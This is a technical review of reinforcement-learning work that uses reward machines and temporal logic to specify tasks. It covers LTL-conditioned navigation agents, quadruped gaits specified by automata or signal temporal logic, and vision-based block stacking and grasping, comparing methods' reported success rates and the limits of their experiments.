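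The ZoneEnv results are weak evidence about unseen tasks, because the agent had almost certainly practised every possible formula during training. Each formula had one or two stages, with one colour to reach and one to avoid in each stage, and no colour could occur twice. Four colours allow only 12 one-stage formulas and 24 two-stage ones, while training ran for 20 million steps, or at least 20,000 episodes. Longer tasks gave too little reward to learn from. Generalization was better tested on a grid of letters, where agents trained on up to three stages averaged a reward of 0.98 out of 1 on six-stage formulas. The average fell to 0.57 on tasks with three sequences to complete in parallel, when training had included at most two.

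### DeepLTL

DeepLTL represents the remaining task as a list of stages. Software builds the automaton for the new formula and searches it for every path that leads to a cycle through an accepting state. Each path becomes a sequence of pairs specifying what to reach next and what to avoid on the way. For the example above, the sequence is (yellow, avoid red), (green, avoid red). The agent has also learned to estimate how well it would do on any sequence from its current position. It follows the sequence with the highest estimate and chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

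Training therefore requires no formulas. In ZoneEnv, again with the Point robot, Jackermeier and Abate trained a policy for 15 million steps on random sequences of at most two stages, starting with simple ones. They then tested the policy on six formulas they had written. The baselines were LTL2Action and GCRL-LTL, a 2023 method that learns to reach any single proposition and plans a route through the automaton. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes.

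| Task | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, then yellow with no blue in between; magenta at any time | 60 | 85 | 92 |
| green before any blue, then yellow and blue in either order | 14 | 85 | 91 |
| blue or green, and yellow, and magenta, in any order | 67 | 89 | 96 |
| blue before any magenta or yellow, then green | 69 | 87 | 90 |
| blue or magenta, then yellow, with no green until the end | 66 | 85 | 91 |
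| yellow, but via magenta if the robot touches green or blue first | 93 | 89 | 98 |

DeepLTL's success rates were only 3 to 9 points higher than GCRL-LTL's, but its successful runs were also shorter. They averaged 106 to 303 steps, depending on the task, compared with 137 to 452 for GCRL-LTL. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) retested DeepLTL on four of the six tasks and got success rates within two points of the original ones.

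Although the formulas were new to the agent, they often required familiar behaviour. A robot can complete each of the last three tasks in one or two stages, the length it had practised. Two harder formulas, whose automata have 15 and 19 states, provide stronger evidence. DeepLTL succeeded on them 92 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 and 66 per cent for RAD-embeddings, a method that encodes the whole automaton at once and had done about as well as DeepLTL on the six tasks.

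Jackermeier and Abate also designed a layout to expose a weakness in GCRL-LTL. The robot had to reach green or yellow without touching blue, and reach magenta at some point, with green the riskier choice. GCRL-LTL ignores the blue zones when it plans, and it succeeded in 9 per cent of episodes, compared with 50 per cent for LTL2Action and 80 per cent for DeepLTL. Because the layout was designed for this purpose, the gap gives little indication of how often the weakness would matter elsewhere.

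### Whether the agent needs to look ahead

Vaezipoor and colleagues had used a small grid whose doors lock behind the agent to argue against working on one stage at a time. A myopic agent, which considers only the current stage, fails half the time because it completes the first stage in the wrong room and then cannot complete the second. HRM showed a milder form of this weakness in the HalfCheetah lap task, where rushing each stage only delayed the agent.

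Guo and colleagues nevertheless went back to single stages. Their method, GenZ-LTL, trains a policy on one goal and one set of things to avoid, and it treats avoidance as a hard constraint instead of a penalty to trade against speed. It also simplifies the sensor data. Within a stage, the robot needs only the locations of the target and the forbidden zones, so the method merges the readings for all forbidden colours by taking the shortest distance in each direction.

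On four longer formulas, one of which requires the agent to reach blue, green, yellow and blue again with restrictions along the way, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 97 to 99 per cent of episodes and DeepLTL in 78 to 91. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to DeepLTL's policy receiving longer sequences than it had in training, whereas GenZ-LTL's policy always receives a single stage, however long the formula is.

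Ordinary ZoneEnv favours this approach because visiting a zone changes nothing. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) removes that advantage by making all green zones disappear once the robot enters a purple one. It also introduces a simulated warehouse, where the robot carries crates and vases between regions and several propositions can be true at once. The paper's method, StructLTL, keeps DeepLTL's sequences but replaces lists of acceptable events with short logical expressions. For example, if a stage accepts {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}, the policy receives "a and not c". The table gives the range of success rates, in per cent, across each group of tasks.

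| Tasks | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones, no need to look ahead | 18–91 | 85–96 | 92–100 | 93–99 |
| Zones, looking ahead needed | 28–35 | 78–89 | 49–65 | 92–94 |
| Warehouse, complex combinations of events | 6–62 | 52–67 | 6–78 (without merged readings) | 84–97 |

Both camps were right about their own test environments. Working on one stage at a time succeeds when finishing a stage cannot spoil a later one, and GenZ-LTL needed fewer steps than StructLTL in the zone tasks. The success rate of this approach falls to about half when an early choice can remove a later goal. This often happens in real tasks, where a robot can block its own path or use up something it will need.

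In a stricter test of novelty, also in the warehouse, the agents trained on stages that required at most two propositions to be true at once, and then faced stages that required three. StructLTL succeeded in 77 to 97 per cent of episodes across six such tasks, while DeepLTL succeeded in at most 12 per cent on three of them. Success on these tasks is better evidence that a policy can recombine what it has learned than success on a new formula made of familiar stages.

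### What the zones leave out

All of these methods depend on correct labels. Vaezipoor and colleagues assume a noise-free labelling function, and the later studies also take the labelling function as given. The sensors make the tasks easier too, because they give the robot separate distance readings for each colour, so it never has to recognise a colour in an image. GenZ-LTL's merged readings depend on this separation, and Jackermeier and colleagues could not use them in the warehouse.

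Point is also easier to control than HalfCheetah because it moves on a flat plane with two controls and has no legs to coordinate. A poor movement usually wastes a few steps, although touching a wall ends the episode in DeepLTL's version. A high success rate here is evidence that the policy can interpret a new task, but much weaker evidence that the approach would work on a robot that is hard to control.

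Random generators produced the training formulas, and researchers wrote the test formulas by hand or sampled them from templates. None came from someone who needed a robot to do something. Such a user may ask for something that is impossible in the environment. Guo and colleagues tested one such case by offering the robot a choice between magenta and a place that was both blue and green, in a layout where no zones overlapped. GenZ-LTL stopped looking for the overlap after a time limit and went to magenta, while the other methods tended to get stuck looking for it. The engineer had to add the time limit because neither the formula nor the automaton specifies which events are possible.

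## Walking robots: gaits specified by rules

A four-legged robot is harder to control than Point, the robot in the zone tasks, because it may have to coordinate twelve joints while keeping its balance. In the studies of walking robots, the automaton specifies the robot's gait, the repeating order in which its feet touch the ground, rather than where it should go. In a trot, for example, each front foot moves together with the diagonally opposite back foot, and the two pairs alternate.

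The usual reward function for a walking robot rewards following a commanded speed and penalizes energy use. This often produces good walking, but it doesn't let the engineer choose the gait. Engineers can specify a gait by rewarding the robot for copying a reference motion, but such motions take a lot of work to obtain and leave the robot little room to vary its movement. DeFazio and Zhang (2021), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies with Reward Machines*, instead wrote a reward machine that specifies only which feet should be on the ground, and in what order. They believed it was the first use of reward machines for legged robots. DeFazio, Hayamizu and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Quadruped Locomotion Policies Using Logical Rules*, extended the method to six gaits and a physical robot.

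### Why a gait needs memory

A trotting robot alternates between lifting its front-left and back-right feet and lifting the other two. When all four feet are on the ground, the pair it should lift next depends on which pair it lifted last. The feet are in the same place either way, so a reward for lifting the correct pair is non-Markovian.

The controller chooses an action about 50 times a second, so many time steps can pass between one lift and the next. A policy given a record of all those steps would have to learn which part of it matters. The machine state reduces the record to the last pose the robot reached.

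The speeds of a real robot's joints or the tilt of its body may also differ depending on which pair of legs moved last, and a policy could learn to use those differences. Only an experiment can therefore show how much the machine state helps.

### The trotting machine

The machine uses four propositions, P_FL, P_FR, P_BL and P_BR. Each is true when the front-left, front-right, back-left or back-right foot touches the ground. There are two machine states, q₀ and q₁, and no terminal state, because walking has no natural end:

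- From q₀, the machine moves to q₁ when P_FL ∧ P_BR ∧ ¬P_FR ∧ ¬P_BL is true.
- From q₁, it moves back to q₀ when P_FR ∧ P_BL ∧ ¬P_FL ∧ ¬P_BR is true.
- In every other case, it stays where it is.

An engineer can specify a different two-beat gait by changing only the two formulas. In a pace, the two feet on each side move together. In a bound, the two front feet move together, and so do the two back feet.

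| Gait | Only these feet on the ground: q₀ → q₁ | Only these feet on the ground: q₁ → q₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Trot | front-left, back-right | front-right, back-left |
| Pace | front-left, back-left | front-right, back-right |
| Bound | front-left, front-right | back-left, back-right |

On most steps, the robot receives an ordinary walking reward. DeFazio and Zhang used

R = Δx − |Δy| − E,

where Δx is the distance moved forwards, Δy the sideways drift and E a measure of energy use. When the robot completes both poses and the machine returns to q₀, it receives a bonus instead:

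b · tanh(10Δx) − b · tanh(10|Δy|), with b = 10,000.

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The bonus depends on forward movement, so the robot gains nothing by trotting in place. The 2024 version rewards every change of pose by multiplying that step's walking reward by 1,000.

The robot could exploit such a large bonus through shortcuts, so the researchers added rules to block them. In the first version, a foot counted as lifted only if the body tilted by less than 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. In the 2024 version, a foot had to rise more than 3 centimetres during training. More pose changes also mean more reward, so the robot would learn to shuffle its feet as fast as it could. DeFazio and colleagues therefore gave it a gait-frequency command, which sets the minimum number of time steps before the reward machine may change state again. The reward then depends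 on how long ago the last state change happened, so they added a timer to the robot's observations. A plain automaton would need an extra state for each time step to do the same job.

The timer also lets an operator speed up or slow down the footfalls while the robot is walking, because the researchers trained each policy on a range of frequencies.

### From a simulated Minitaur to a simulated A1

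DeFazio and Zhang first tested the three gaits on a simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight joints. They compared SAC with CRM against a baseline that used SAC with the same rewards but no machine state. They trained each method three times per gait, for 800,000 steps per run. The agent with the reward machine learned faster in all three gaits.

CRM's replays suit this task because a robot that reaches the second pose while the machine is still in q₀ can learn from the bonus that pose would earn in q₁. The baseline had neither these replays nor access to the machine state, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

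A revised version of the paper removed that ambiguity. It used a simulated Unitree A1, a commercial four-legged robot, with a 35-dimensional state and actions that set target angles for 12 joints. SAC received the machine state as an extra input, as in the cross-product baseline, and trained for five million steps in each of five runs per gait. The four baselines lacked the machine state, so the reward was non-Markovian for them. One of them, Gait-Augmented, could observe which feet were on the ground.

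The agent with the machine state accumulated reward faster than all four baselines. Since a high reward does not prove that the robot has learned the intended gait, DeFazio and Zhang also counted correct pose changes over 100 steps. The agent with the machine state made the most in trotting and bounding, but Gait-Augmented made about as many in pacing. This may be because a pacing body rocks from side to side, so its motion already indicates which pair of legs moved last, but the experiment did not test this.

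The agent with the machine state followed the gait but did not travel the farthest. This is expected, since most of its reward came from pose changes.

### Six gaits and a better test of the machine state

The 2024 study added a walk and two gaits of the researchers' own, Three-One and Half-Bound. The machines for trotting, pacing and bounding have two states each, and the others have at most five. DeFazio and colleagues also replaced SAC with PPO, which rules out CRM's replays, so any advantage in this study comes from the machine state itself.

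They trained 4,096 simulated robots in parallel on hilly ground, for 100 million steps in total for most gaits. At 50 steps a second, that is about 23 days of walking. They then repeated the training with three reduced versions of the method, using five random seeds for each version and gait:

- The first version removed the machine state from the robot's observations.
- The second removed it but added the current foot contacts.
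- The third removed it but added the foot contacts and the observations from the previous 12 steps.

All versions had the same reward. The full method learned faster in all six gaits, and the gap was widest for the walk, Three-One and especially Half-Bound, which have more complex footfalls. Adding foot contacts made little difference, probably because the policy could already estimate them from the joints. Adding 12 steps of history did not help either.

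The last result is weaker than it looks, because this version may sometimes have lacked the information it needed. Its 12-step window covers 0.24 seconds, and in most gaits the frequency command required the robot to wait 6 to 12 steps between pose changes. At the slowest setting, the previous change is at the edge of the window when the next one is due. The researchers did not test a recurrent network, which could have learned what to remember.

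The measure of success also favours the reward machine. If the robot changes pose every six steps and earns a similar walking reward on each step, the bonus accounts for more than 99 per cent of its total. The learning curves therefore mostly show how often the robot made the correct pose change while following its speed command. That is the right measure of whether a robot learned a gait, but it provides little evidence about whether the robot walks better.

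DeFazio and colleagues tested whether having different gaits is useful by running the trained policies on six kinds of simulated terrain. The table gives the average energy per metre, in the study's own units, and the average number of falls.

| Gait | Energy, flat | Energy, steep uphill | Energy, steep downhill | Falls, steep uphill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 2,165 | 5,232 | 2,607 | 5.5 |
| Bound | 4,658 | 5,119 | 3,188 | 5.7 |
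| Pace | 2,999 | 3,489 | 2,243 | 3.1 |
| Walk | 4,272 | 6,049 | 2,828 | 2.7 |
| Three-One | 3,146 | 4,119 | 2,510 | 3.2 |
| Half-Bound | 4,873 | 5,936 | 3,594 | 7.9 |

Trotting used the least energy on the gentler terrains, but pacing used the least on steep slopes. No robot fell on flat ground. Walking resulted in the fewest falls on all other terrains except the gentle downhill slope. The walking robots moved at half the speed of the others, which may explain some of the difference in falls.

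### On a physical robot

DeFazio and colleagues then ran all six policies on a physical A1 without further training. Training had included varied friction, external pushes and noisy observations to prepare the policies for the physical robot. An operator steered the robot along an outdoor concrete walkway with a joystick and raised and lowered the gait frequency during each trial. The researchers report that every gait transferred with the intended order of footfalls and that the robot followed the changes in frequency.

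The test on the physical robot is a demonstration rather than a measurement, because the paper doesn't report the number of trials or falls, and none of the reduced versions ran on the robot. It still goes beyond the simulated benchmarks. The policy needs the machine state while walking, so the labelling function must also work on the robot, where force sensors in the feet detect the contacts.

A gait also tolerates labelling errors better than the coffee task does. If a sensor falsely reports the expected pose, the machine changes state too early and the robot may miss a step. But the machine has no failure state, and the robot gets another chance at the correct pose within a fraction of a second. The researchers did not measure how often the sensors were wrong, so the trials can't show how much error the method can tolerate.

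### Rules with a margin: signal temporal logic

A foot-contact formula is either true or false, so a robot that nearly reaches the correct pose gets no more credit than one that is far from it. Signal temporal logic (STL) offers a graded alternative. It keeps "always" and "eventually" from linear temporal logic but applies them to real-valued signals over a limited period. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the body rolls by at most 10 degrees".

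Each formula has a robustness score, which is positive if the robot satisfies the formula and negative if it does not. The size of the score is the margin:

- For an inequality f(x) ≥ 0, the score is f(x).
- For "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two scores. For "φ or ψ", it is the larger.
- For "always φ" over a period, it is the lowest score that φ has in that period. For "eventually φ", it is the highest.

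If the body rolls by 4, 7 and then 12 degrees against a limit of 10, the margins are 6, 3 and −2. The score for "always within the limit" is −2.

Atasever, Bakirci and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Gait-Aware Quadruped Locomotion with Temporal Logic Specifications*, used such scores to train a simulated Barkour, a four-legged robot from Google. The exact minimum makes a poor training reward because it reflects only the worst margin. If the body is rolling too far, better footfalls don't raise the score at all. They therefore combined margins z₁, …, z_K with a soft minimum:

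Σₖ πₖzₖ, where πₖ = exp(−βzₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βzⱼ).

This is a weighted average in which the worst margins count most. It equals the plain average when β is 0 and approaches the minimum as β grows. For margins of 1 and 3, it gives about 1.5 at β = 0.5 and 1.9 at β = 0.1. The study used 0.5 for walking and trotting and 0.1 for bounding. At 0.1, margins of −1 and 3 combine to about 0.6, so the score can be positive even when the robot is breaking a rule.

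The reward has one such score for safety, one for following the commanded speed and one for the gait pattern. A tanh function limits each score to between −1 and 1, and the reward is their weighted sum minus a small penalty for torque. The robot therefore gets a graded signal at every step, whereas the reward machine gives its bonus only when the pose changes.

The gait rules depend on the commanded speed. Barkour should use a walking trot up to 0.7 metres per second, a trot up to 1.7 and a bound above that. The engineers wrote the form of each rule and took most of the numbers from reference runs. Atasever and colleagues trained three specialised policies, one for each speed range, recorded 50 runs from each, and set the thresholds at quantiles of the recorded values. For example, they could set the limit on an error at its 99th percentile in the reference runs. The rules for trotting require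 exactly two feet to be on the ground at least 70 per cent of the time, and those two feet to be a diagonal pair at least 99 per cent of that time.

The recorded runs make the rules realistic, but using them meant the engineers needed policies that could already trot and bound before they could finish specifying either gait. The foot-contact machine needs no such data. The STL reward had the advantage of producing a single policy that covers all three speed ranges.

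Atasever and colleagues also trained baseline policies with a standard hand-written reward, once with its original tuned settings and once in their own training setup. They ran each policy 20 times at each of nine speeds and counted a run as a success if the average forward speed was within 15 per cent of the commanded speed. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for the STL policy and the better of the two baselines.

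| Commanded speed (m/s) | STL, straight ahead | Tuned baseline, straight ahead | STL, also turning and moving sideways | Tuned baseline, also turning and moving sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.7 to 1.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 100 | about 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 2.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When moving straight ahead, the tuned baseline used less energy at low speeds and the STL policy used less at 1.3 metres per second and above. The researchers attribute the advantage at high speed to the gait, since the STL policy switched to something like a bound while the baseline kept trotting. The evidence for this is indirect. Success depends only on speed, so a robot could succeed with the wrong footfalls. The tuned baseline also kept its original range of training speeds, which may explain some of its failures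 at 2 metres per second.

### What the automaton contributes

The Barkour policy learned distinct gaits without a machine that tracks the last pose, so such a machine is not necessary for learning a gait. The policy instead observed the last 15 steps (0.3 seconds) of its own motion, and its reward covered the last 24 to 30 steps. A window of 12 steps had not helped the A1. Barkour's graded reward, longer window or simpler gaits may explain the difference, but no experiment has run both methods on the same robot.

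An automaton specifies order more exactly than the three gait rules for trotting on Barkour, none of which requires the two diagonal pairs of legs to take turns. In principle, a robot could satisfy those rules by lifting the same pair repeatedly, but it alternates because that is how a four-legged body keeps moving forwards. The A1's reward machine gives no bonus for lifting the same pair twice in a row. Physics may make such a rule unnecessary for familiar gaits, but an invented gait such as Half-Bound depends on the engineer being able to specify the order.

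Barkour's controller also contains something close to a small automaton. To prevent rapid switching between gaits, the controller changes from trotting to bounding when the commanded speed rises above 1.75 metres per second, and changes back only when the speed falls below 1.45. At 1.6 metres per second, the correct gait depends on which gait the robot was already using. The policy receives the current gait as an input, as the A1's policy receives the machine state.

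A clock is another possible source of memory. Other researchers had already specified gaits by fixing when each leg should swing and when it should support the body, and some had used a language model to generate the specification. DeFazio and colleagues argue that their machines are easier to write and cover more gaits, but their baselines did not include a clock. A machine with two states in a loop is much like a clock that advances when the feet reach the next pose instead of after a fixed time. The experiments show that having this signal helps, but not whether a clock would have helped as much.

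### From two states to long tasks

The gap between the full method and its reduced versions is wider for the walk, Three-One and Half-Bound than for the two-state gaits, which suggests that the machine state matters more as the sequence gets longer. But the machines have at most five states, and the gaits also differ in how hard they are for the robot to perform. DeFazio and colleagues trained a separate policy for each gait and did not study how to switch between gaits.

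A gait also lacks most of what makes long tasks difficult. The robot can reach the next pose in a fraction of a second, so it finds the bonus quickly, and no early choice short of a fall can spoil a later stage. In the Water World task with three pairs of colours, by contrast, the agent has to work through a machine that tracks 27 combinations, some of which are rare early in training. A trotting robot's machine has only two states, and the robot passes through both several times a second. A 20-second episode can contain more than 160 pose changes, and at each one the policy needs to know only which of the two poses came last.

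## Robot manipulation with hand-coded event detectors

When a robot arm stacks or sorts blocks, the reward machine changes state only when the arm picks up a block or puts one down, which is far less often than with a trotting robot. But the robot has to work out from a camera image whether to pick up a block or put one down next. Camacho, Varley and colleagues tested reward machines on such tasks in a 2020 workshop paper, *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*. Camacho and colleagues added more stacking tasks in a 2021 conference paper.

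### Choosing a pixel

The arm is a UR5, a commercial model, simulated in the physics engine PyBullet. A camera pointed straight down at a 1 by 0.5 metre work surface takes colour images of 320 by 160 pixels. The agent chooses "pick" or "place" and the pixel at which to do it, which gives 2 × 51,200 = 102,400 possible actions. A depth camera supplies the height.

A DQN would normally be impractical with so many actions. Here the DQN uses two 43-layer convolutional networks, one to map the value of picking at each pixel of the image and the other to map the value of placing there. The agent takes the action with the highest value on either map. Convolutional networks process all parts of an image the same way, so when a block moves, the high values move with it, and the agent doesn't have to learn each pixel separately.

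Each action is a complete pick or place, so the agent does not have to learn to move the joints. Stacking two blocks takes two correct actions, and putting three blocks in their places takes six.

### A machine read from demonstrations

An engineer hard-coded the event detectors. In the kitting task, the arm has to put a red, a green and a blue block on their designated plates in a container. The task uses 15 propositions, five for each block, covering whether the block is in the gripper, on the table, or on each of the three plates.

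Software then builds the graph from demonstrations. It runs the detectors on every state in a demonstration and records which propositions are true. Each distinct set of true propositions becomes a machine state, and an edge connects any two consecutive sets. The last set in the demonstration is the goal. A formula computes the rewards from the graph, so nobody has to choose each one.

It is unclear whether people or a script gave the demonstrations. Camacho and colleagues call them "handcrafted" and say they generated them in separate episodes, with the objects in random positions. The agent's memory held 1,000 demonstrated steps, enough for 500 two-step stacking episodes. That quantity suggests a script, though a person could have produced them.

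For kitting, the demonstrations always placed the red block first, then green, then blue, which gives a chain of seven machine states. Allowing any order would give a graph of up to 20 states, 8 with an empty gripper and 12 with a block in it. The fixed order worked slightly better, and the researchers conjecture that it usefully guided the agent's exploration.

A graph made this way contains only what happened in the demonstrations. If no demonstrator put the red block on the blue block's plate, the graph has no state for that mistake, and the engineer has to decide what reward the mistake should get.

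The machine also has no memory: its next state depends only on which propositions are true now, so a lookup table could replace it. Camacho and colleagues chose this design deliberately to show that reward machines can help even when the reward is Markovian. Counterfactual replay would add nothing here, because the robot's physical state already determines the machine state. In this report's terms, their full method is the cross-product baseline with potential-based shaping.

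### A potential that makes the optimal value zero

The potential of a machine state u is

Φ(u) = γ^dist(u),

where dist(u) is the smallest number of edges between u and the goal. The reward for moving from u to u′ is γΦ(u′) − Φ(u), and this replaces the usual reward of 1 for finishing.

Stacking two blocks needs three machine states: both blocks on the table, one block in the gripper, and the finished stack. With γ = 0.7, their potentials are 0.49 (0.7²), 0.7 and 1. The table lists the reward for each kind of step.

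| Step | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up a block | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 | 0 |
| Leave both blocks on the table | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 | −0.147 |
| Stack the held block on the other | 0.7 × 1 − 0.7 | 0 |
| Keep holding the block | 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.7 | −0.21 |
| Put the held block back on the table | 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.7 | −0.357 |

A step that makes progress earns a reward of 0, and every other step earns a negative reward. The optimal value of every state is therefore 0, which the agent gets by making progress at every step. The value of a wrong action is its immediate negative reward, because the agent can act perfectly afterwards and lose nothing more.

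If the agent starts d edges from the goal and finishes after n actions, the discounted rewards add up to γⁿ − γᵈ, because the terms in between cancel. With γ = 0.7 and d = 2, stacking in two actions gives 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, taking three gives 0.343 − 0.49 = −0.147, and never finishing gives −0.49.

A perfect policy earns zero only if a single action is enough to cross each edge and works reliably. If each of the two stages took ten small movements, a perfect policy would need 20 actions and earn 0.7²⁰ − 0.49, or about −0.489, which is almost the same as never finishing. This may partly explain why shaping helped the arm but not the agents in Water World, where each stage takes many steps.

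Camacho and colleagues argue that values near zero make training a large network more stable by keeping its weight updates small. They did not compare their potential function with another, so the experiments don't isolate this benefit.

The 2021 paper compares the learned values with the optimal ones. The table shows the highest value on each map during one stacking episode.

| Situation and action | Optimal | Shaping and machine state | Shaping only |
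|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks on the table: pick (correct) | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| Both blocks on the table: place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| One block in the gripper: pick | −0.21 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| One block in the gripper: place (correct) | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

Both agents prefer the correct action in both situations, but the agent that also observes the machine state prefers it by 0.131 and 0.294, compared with 0.017 and 0.038 for the agent that has only shaping. The shaping-only agent's margins are so small that a slight error in either map can reverse its choice.

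One of the full method's values is far too low. It assigns −0.355 to picking with a full gripper, instead of the listed −0.21, which is very close to the penalty for putting the block back on the table. The error does no harm because it only makes a wrong action look worse.

### Why the agent confuses picking with placing

The researchers compared four versions of DQN. Plain DQN received a reward only for finishing the task. The other three added the shaped reward, the machine state as an input, or both.

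Plain DQN learned a very poor policy for stacking two red blocks, partly because it was rarely rewarded. Shaping alone did better, but the agent still sometimes tried to place when it should have picked. Giving the agent the machine state alone was enough for this two-step task, and combining it with shaping worked best. In 2020, Camacho and colleagues reported that the agent with both needed 200 training steps to do well, while the agent with shaping alone needed 1,500 to reach an acceptable success rate. They did not link these figures to either of their two tasks.

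The agent can confuse picking up with placing because the correct pixel is on a red block in both cases. The arm should pick up a block if there are two on the table, but if there is only one, it is already holding the other and should place it on top. The agent therefore has to count the blocks on the table.

Its training does little to teach it to do so. At first, the agent learns mostly from demonstrated steps. These are all correct, so with shaping their target value is 0, and both networks learn to predict 0 on red pixels. As the agent makes its own mistakes, it learns negative values for the rest of the table. After it picks up a block, both maps still show 0 on the remaining block.

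To correct this, the pick network has to learn that picking at a red block is wrong when the gripper is full. It can learn this only from attempts to pick at a red block twice in a row, and its memory contains few of them. Each update also changes only the value of the action the agent took, so the pick network learns nothing from a successful place.

With the machine state as an input, the networks no longer have to count. Camacho and colleagues also checked whether the network was too weak to tell machine states apart from images. When they trained it directly to classify images by machine state, it did so easily and accurately. The network was therefore able to extract this information, but it didn't learn to do so from the rewards alone.

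In 2021, the researchers varied the blocks to make the difference easier to see, and trained each agent for 800 steps.

| Blocks | How the image changes once the arm holds a block | Result with shaping only |
|---|---|---|
| Two red blocks | one red block instead of two | often confused picking with placing |
| Green onto red | the green block is gone | better, but the two maps still looked alike |
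| Small onto big | the small block is gone | learned the task |
| Blocks that change colour when the gripper is full | the remaining block has a new colour | did as well as with the machine state |

The colour-changing blocks are the most informative case. Their colour shows the machine state in the image, so the agent no longer needs it as a separate input. This supports the researchers' explanation that the input helps by making the current stage obvious. It is less clear why a missing small block should be easier to notice than a missing green one, and the researchers don't explain it.

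All four versions also depended on demonstrations, which made up half of each training batch. Camacho and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations on the stacking task. Ten improved the full method considerably, and about 100 worked as well as 500. With none, the version with only the machine state did best, so combining the two signals showed an advantage only when the agent also had demonstrations.

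### Placing three blocks

Kitting needs six correct actions instead of two, and neither shaping nor the machine state was enough by itself. The agent with both signals learned a good policy after 2,000 training steps. The agent with only shaping needed 10,000 steps to reach an acceptable success rate, and the agent with only the machine state never learned a good policy. These step counts differ by a factor of five, but the paper's abstract reports a factor of six. Camacho and colleagues plot the success rates but give no final percentages in the text, so "good" and "acceptable" have no exact meaning.

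The machine state alone sufficed for stacking because the reward for finishing is only two steps away. In kitting, the reward has to propagate back through six estimated values before the first pick looks better than doing nothing. Shaping penalizes a wasted first step immediately, so the agent doesn't have to infer the penalty from a reward at the end of the task. The penalty is only 0.3 × 0.7⁶, or about 0.035, and potential-based shaping doesn't change the difference in value between the first pick and a wasted step.

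Shaping alone was slow even though every agent in the 2020 version had an extra input showing the colour of the block in the gripper. The agents could use this input to tell whether the gripper was holding a block, but they still had to work out from the image which blocks were already on the correct plates.

The ablation separates two uses of the reward machine. The graph provides distances to the goal, which are used to compute the shaped rewards, and the detectors provide the current stage as an input. But this machine's state only encodes the detectors' output, and no version received that output directly. The experiments therefore can't show whether the agent needed the machine's state as an input or whether the detectors' 15 true-or-false values would have worked just as well.

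The experiments also took place only in simulation, where attempts take little time. In the stacking variants, 800 training steps required 32,000 interactions with the environment. At the same rate, 2,000 steps of kitting would require 80,000 attempts to pick or place, which would take a physical arm more than nine days at ten seconds per attempt.

### Different actions for different stages

Camacho's arm picks up a block in a single action. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (Li, Zaman and colleagues, 2025), the task is the grasp itself. The agent controls a five-fingered hand and must hold each object in a way that suits a purpose, such as pulling a handle or twisting a screwdriver.

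The researchers wrote a machine with two working stages, approach and grasping, and three endings: success, failure, and an object knocked out of reach. Each working stage has a set of actions, a reward function and a selection of the sensor data, which together they call a context.

| | Approach | Grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | move the hand in three dimensions, with the fingers disabled | make smaller hand movements and bend each of the five fingers |
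| Reward at each step | higher near the grasp location, with a penalty for every point of contact | higher for more points of contact and for balanced forces and torques |
| Next stage | grasping, or out of reach | success, failure, or out of reach |

Touching the object therefore reduces the agent's reward in the first stage and increases it in the second. Changes of stage also have rewards. The reward for reaching the grasp location is larger than anything the agent can get during the approach, so it gains nothing by lingering there. A successful grasp brings a large reward, plus a bonus if friction can hold the object at every point of contact.

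A full reward machine already allows a different reward function in each state. The contextual version adds restrictions on actions and inputs. Disabling the fingers at first gives an untrained hand fewer ways to knock the object over, but it works only because an engineer knows that the fingers aren't needed yet.

Besides the reward machine, the researchers supplied a separate, pretrained network that chose one of six types of grasp, and they computed the grasp locations from an annotated dataset. The agent had to learn only how to reach the location and close the hand.

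Li and colleagues trained the method with PPO for up to 5 million steps on 26 tasks involving 20 objects. The simulator added random errors of up to 3 millimetres to the object's position and 11.5 degrees to its orientation. They compared the method with two earlier methods, IPPO and LPPO, and with the same reward machine trained with SAC. They tested each on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent, with results from a physical robot in the last column.

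| Purpose | Machine with PPO | Machine with SAC | IPPO | LPPO | Machine with PPO, physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 88 | 63 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Pull | 100 | 100 | 86 | 76 | 80 |
| Press | 96 | 33 | 76 | 29 | 60 |
| Twist | 91 | 49 | 74 | 67 | 70 |
| Lever | 93 | 95 | 70 | 90 | not tested |
| Wrap the hand round | 100 | 60 | 89 | 67 | 100 |
| Hold by the handle | 97 | 75 | 98 | 97 | 100 |
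| Overall | 95 | 61 | 84 | 71 | 83.3 |

The machine with PPO was also the fastest, averaging 273 steps per episode compared with 391 for IPPO, the next fastest. The researchers attribute the better results to rewarding both changes of stage and behaviour within a stage, since IPPO rewards only the first and LPPO only the second. That is plausible, but IPPO and LPPO are separate methods, not reduced versions of this one. Li and colleagues also did not test the machine without its restrictions on actions or its selection of sensor data, so the results don't show how much this context contributes.

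The choice of learner mattered more than the choice between the reward machine and the earlier methods. Replacing PPO with SAC lowered the success rate by 34 percentage points, while IPPO, an earlier method, was only 11 points behind. SAC had beaten PPO in Sun and Lespérance's tests, but those tests relied on counterfactual experience, which neither learner used here.

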